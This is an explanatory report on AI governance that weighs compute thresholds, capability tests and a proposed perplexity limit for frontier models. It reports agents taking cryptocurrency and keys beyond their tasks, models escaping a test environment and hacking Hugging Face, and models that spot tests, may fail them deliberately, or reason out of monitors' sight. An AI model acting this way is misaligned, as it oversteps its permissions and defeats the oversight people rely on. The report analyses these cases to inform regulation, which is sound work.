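### A drive for resources, or too much zeal?

An October 2026 report describes an OpenAI agent that took cryptocurrency to finish a task it already had, which makes its purpose clearer than ROME's. In the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigators traced the motive to the way a test was scored. METR found that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised deployment, so it is important to know which motives such agents might have.

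An over-eager agent and an agent with a general drive for resources might take the same money, but the over-eager agent should stop once it has what it needs for the task. The other would keep acquiring resources after the task was finished, and would also acquire them during unrelated tasks where they didn't help. By this standard, the OpenAI and Hugging Face cases look more like over-eagerness, and ROME's behaviour is hard to classify.

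Bottleneck Labs' trial is also evidence against a strong general drive for resources in the models it used. Almost all of the agents slept for most of the trial, even though their instructions were to make money. They may have had no good ideas, but an agent with such a drive would probably have kept looking for some.

The difference would matter less if the task had no natural end. Finishing a report takes a limited amount of compute, but an agent told to maximize its earnings never has enough. Over-eagerness could then make it gather resources indefinitely, even if its owner never gave it a separate goal of getting more compute.

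Training could also turn over-eagerness into a drive, as it did for the agent that collected keys. If taking extra compute raised an agent's score on many different tasks, reinforcement learning might strengthen the habit of taking it. Developers could test for this by offering an agent extra compute on tasks where it doesn't affect the result. An agent that cared only about the task would have little reason to take it.

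## Can the amount of compute tell us which AI systems are dangerous?

An AI's motives are hard to observe, and a person can supply harmful ones, so laws on advanced AI need another way to decide which models to cover. The best-known laws use training compute.

### What the legal thresholds trigger

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer uses more than this to train a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task), regulators presume that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them with fines from August 2026.

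The threshold creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold, for example because it has many users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. Those developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's law uses the same threshold, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a law on the most advanced models.

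At Denain and Wu's prices, a training run at the European threshold costs $17–34 million, a tenth as much as one at California's.

### The case for counting FLOP

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that more training compute tends to produce a more capable model, which can usually do more harm. Before a training run starts, the developer also knows roughly how much compute it will take, so regulators can act before the model exists.

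Compute is also hard to hide. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, and a cloud company can see that a customer is using them. A developer can stay under the threshold by training with less compute, but the resulting model is normally weaker. Small companies and universities can't afford runs above the threshold, so they don't have to do the paperwork.

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve closer examination, and to choose safeguards based on what the examination finds. They don't claim that compute measures danger. Such a filter can tolerate some mistakes, such as flagging a harmless model, which wastes some of the developer's time on tests. But if it misses a dangerous model, nobody may examine that model at all, which is a reason to set the threshold low.

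### Strong models below the threshold

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, objected in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model that was released seven months earlier and is more than 20 times its size. She suggested using thresholds that adjust to the models released each year, combined with other signs of risk.

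DeepSeek-V3 shows the same problem at the European threshold. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a third of the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, twice the threshold. Yet DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on the MMLU exam, with 88.5% to GPT-4's 86.4%.

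A defender of thresholds can reply that the main danger comes from new abilities, not from catching up with an old model. Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that the developers with the most compute usually reach a new ability first. If regulators watch those developers, society gets some warning before the ability becomes cheap to develop.

That reply is weaker now because most of Anthropic's 2026 models used under 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run, even if it put no limits on its own research. Smaller runs are also easier to hide. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips.

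In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, but California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blames reliance on the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

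Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. It expects this to affect its own models more than most, because it believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. But if efficiency triples each year, in about two years developers will need only a tenth of the compute to reach the same capability, and the new threshold will be as out of date as the old one is now. Even with a lower threshold, the law might not have covered the hack, because its definition of a loss-of-control incident requires death or bodily injury, and a hack can do great damage without causing either.

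### Biology models

Some models can be dangerous with far less compute because they do only one kind of work. Evo, from the Arc Institute and Stanford University, predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next word. It has 7 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion letters, which takes roughly 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 1/800 of the European threshold.

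In 2025 researchers used Evo and its successor to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses don't infect people, and as a precaution the developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of Evo's training data. Training would have taken about the same amount of compute with those viruses included.

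President Biden's 2023 executive order had a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo was below that threshold too. If a threshold low enough to cover Evo applied to every field, it would also cover many harmless models, so a rule for biology models would have to consider their training data and what they can design.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

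An alternative to measuring compute is to test what a model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that describes dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If tests suggest a model has one of these abilities, the company is supposed to add safeguards before releasing it.

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by asking volunteers to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only internet access scored 25% on average, and those who could also use the model scored 63%. This comparison did not consider how much compute was used to train the model. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, so it released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

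Testers can also look for abilities that a user might add. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, it retrained a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The copy did not reach the company's threshold for high capability in either field. This test is much more informative than the model's training compute, though someone may later find a better way to retrain the model.

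Testing can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. If an attack works once in 100 attempts, testers who try it 50 times have about a 60% chance of seeing no success (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6). Criminals could try thousands of times, give the model better tools or let it run for longer on each attempt.

A model that recognised a test could also fail it deliberately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at spotting fake data and artificial obstacles. In one OpenAI study, though, models that often reasoned about how they were being judged respected warnings more often in real use than in tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use. The study concerned behaviour rather than dangerous abilities, but it shows why a test score may not carry over directly to real use.

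An ability test can also come too late unless the developer first isolates the model securely. Testers need a trained model, and the Hugging Face hack happened during testing.

The companies also have an interest in the results. In November 2026, a group of experts advising California's governor recommended mandatory testing by independent auditors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes METR's Rif Saurous, who told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The group suggested that the state could assign auditors instead of letting the companies hire them.

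### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed a measure that falls between compute and ability tests. Perplexity shows how well a pretrained model predicts text, and comes directly from the loss, L:

perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. GPT-3.5 has a loss of 0.99, which gives a perplexity of 2.7. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and a perplexity of 2.14, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732 and a perplexity of 2.08. OpenAI measured these losses on its own internal code.

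Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68–0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and stay within it until they can better understand and monitor their models. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supports using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

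A perplexity limit avoids the biggest weakness of a compute threshold, which is that compute doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms and data. These improvements let a developer reach a lower loss with the same number of FLOP, and so reach a perplexity limit sooner. Developers can measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, and it could give early warning of abilities that nobody has yet written a test for.

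But companies use different data and split text into tokens in different ways, so Anthropic's figure of 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't mean that Fable predicts text three times as well as GPT-6.2 Astra. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection, and that Pachocki didn't propose a first limit or a date. A regulator would at least need a common set of text that no developer had trained on.

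Perplexity also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining, as Pachocki acknowledges. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming nearly three years apart (thezvi, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Most of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training, especially in reasoning.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures. He agrees that companies need a way to slow down together, and finds loss useful for research and forecasting, but thinks it would make a poor limit. 机器之心 gives the losses together with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

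| Model | Loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Models with lower losses generally score higher, but the gain in score for a given drop in loss varies widely. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by only 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.2 and the November model, the loss fell six times as much, but the score rose by only 6.9 points. A limit on loss could also have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which is more capable.

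*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss sets a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper one. This means a model with a low loss will be very capable, but one with a higher loss may be too.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make a model's loss look worse without harming the finished product. For example, they could change how training ends or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would cost a company almost nothing. To lower a model's ECI score, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

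His most important objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI less safe. Companies would use more reinforcement learning on smaller models, and mistakes in the rewards could teach those models to pursue reward by any means. Anthropic tested four models that went through the same later training, and the larger models scored lower for misaligned behaviour: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest.

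Four models from one company are weak evidence for this, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing tests. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with a lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this, but expects better models to make better monitors too.

He would keep loss as an early warning and add ECI scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results. Companies would also wait some days after training a new model before using it for research.

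This combination covers more than any one measure, but it is designed for general-purpose models. Neither an ECI score nor perplexity on ordinary text would reveal much about Evo, which processes DNA sequences. The ECI also combines many tests into one number, so a model could have a modest score and still be unusually good at one dangerous task.

### Limiting research compute

California's advisers recommend using compute in another way, by requiring developers to disclose how much they use to automate AI development. The state could also cap the compute a company devotes to AI research done by AIs, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. None of this is law yet, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

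Such a cap would be meant to slow the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so the state would not have to identify dangerous models to apply it. It would also cover experiments and AI research agents, which a limit on single training runs leaves out. But the same chips can serve customers one hour and run research agents the next, so auditors would have to see what each job was for. As agents became more efficient, they would also do more research within the same cap, and the state would have to keep lowering it to have the same effect.
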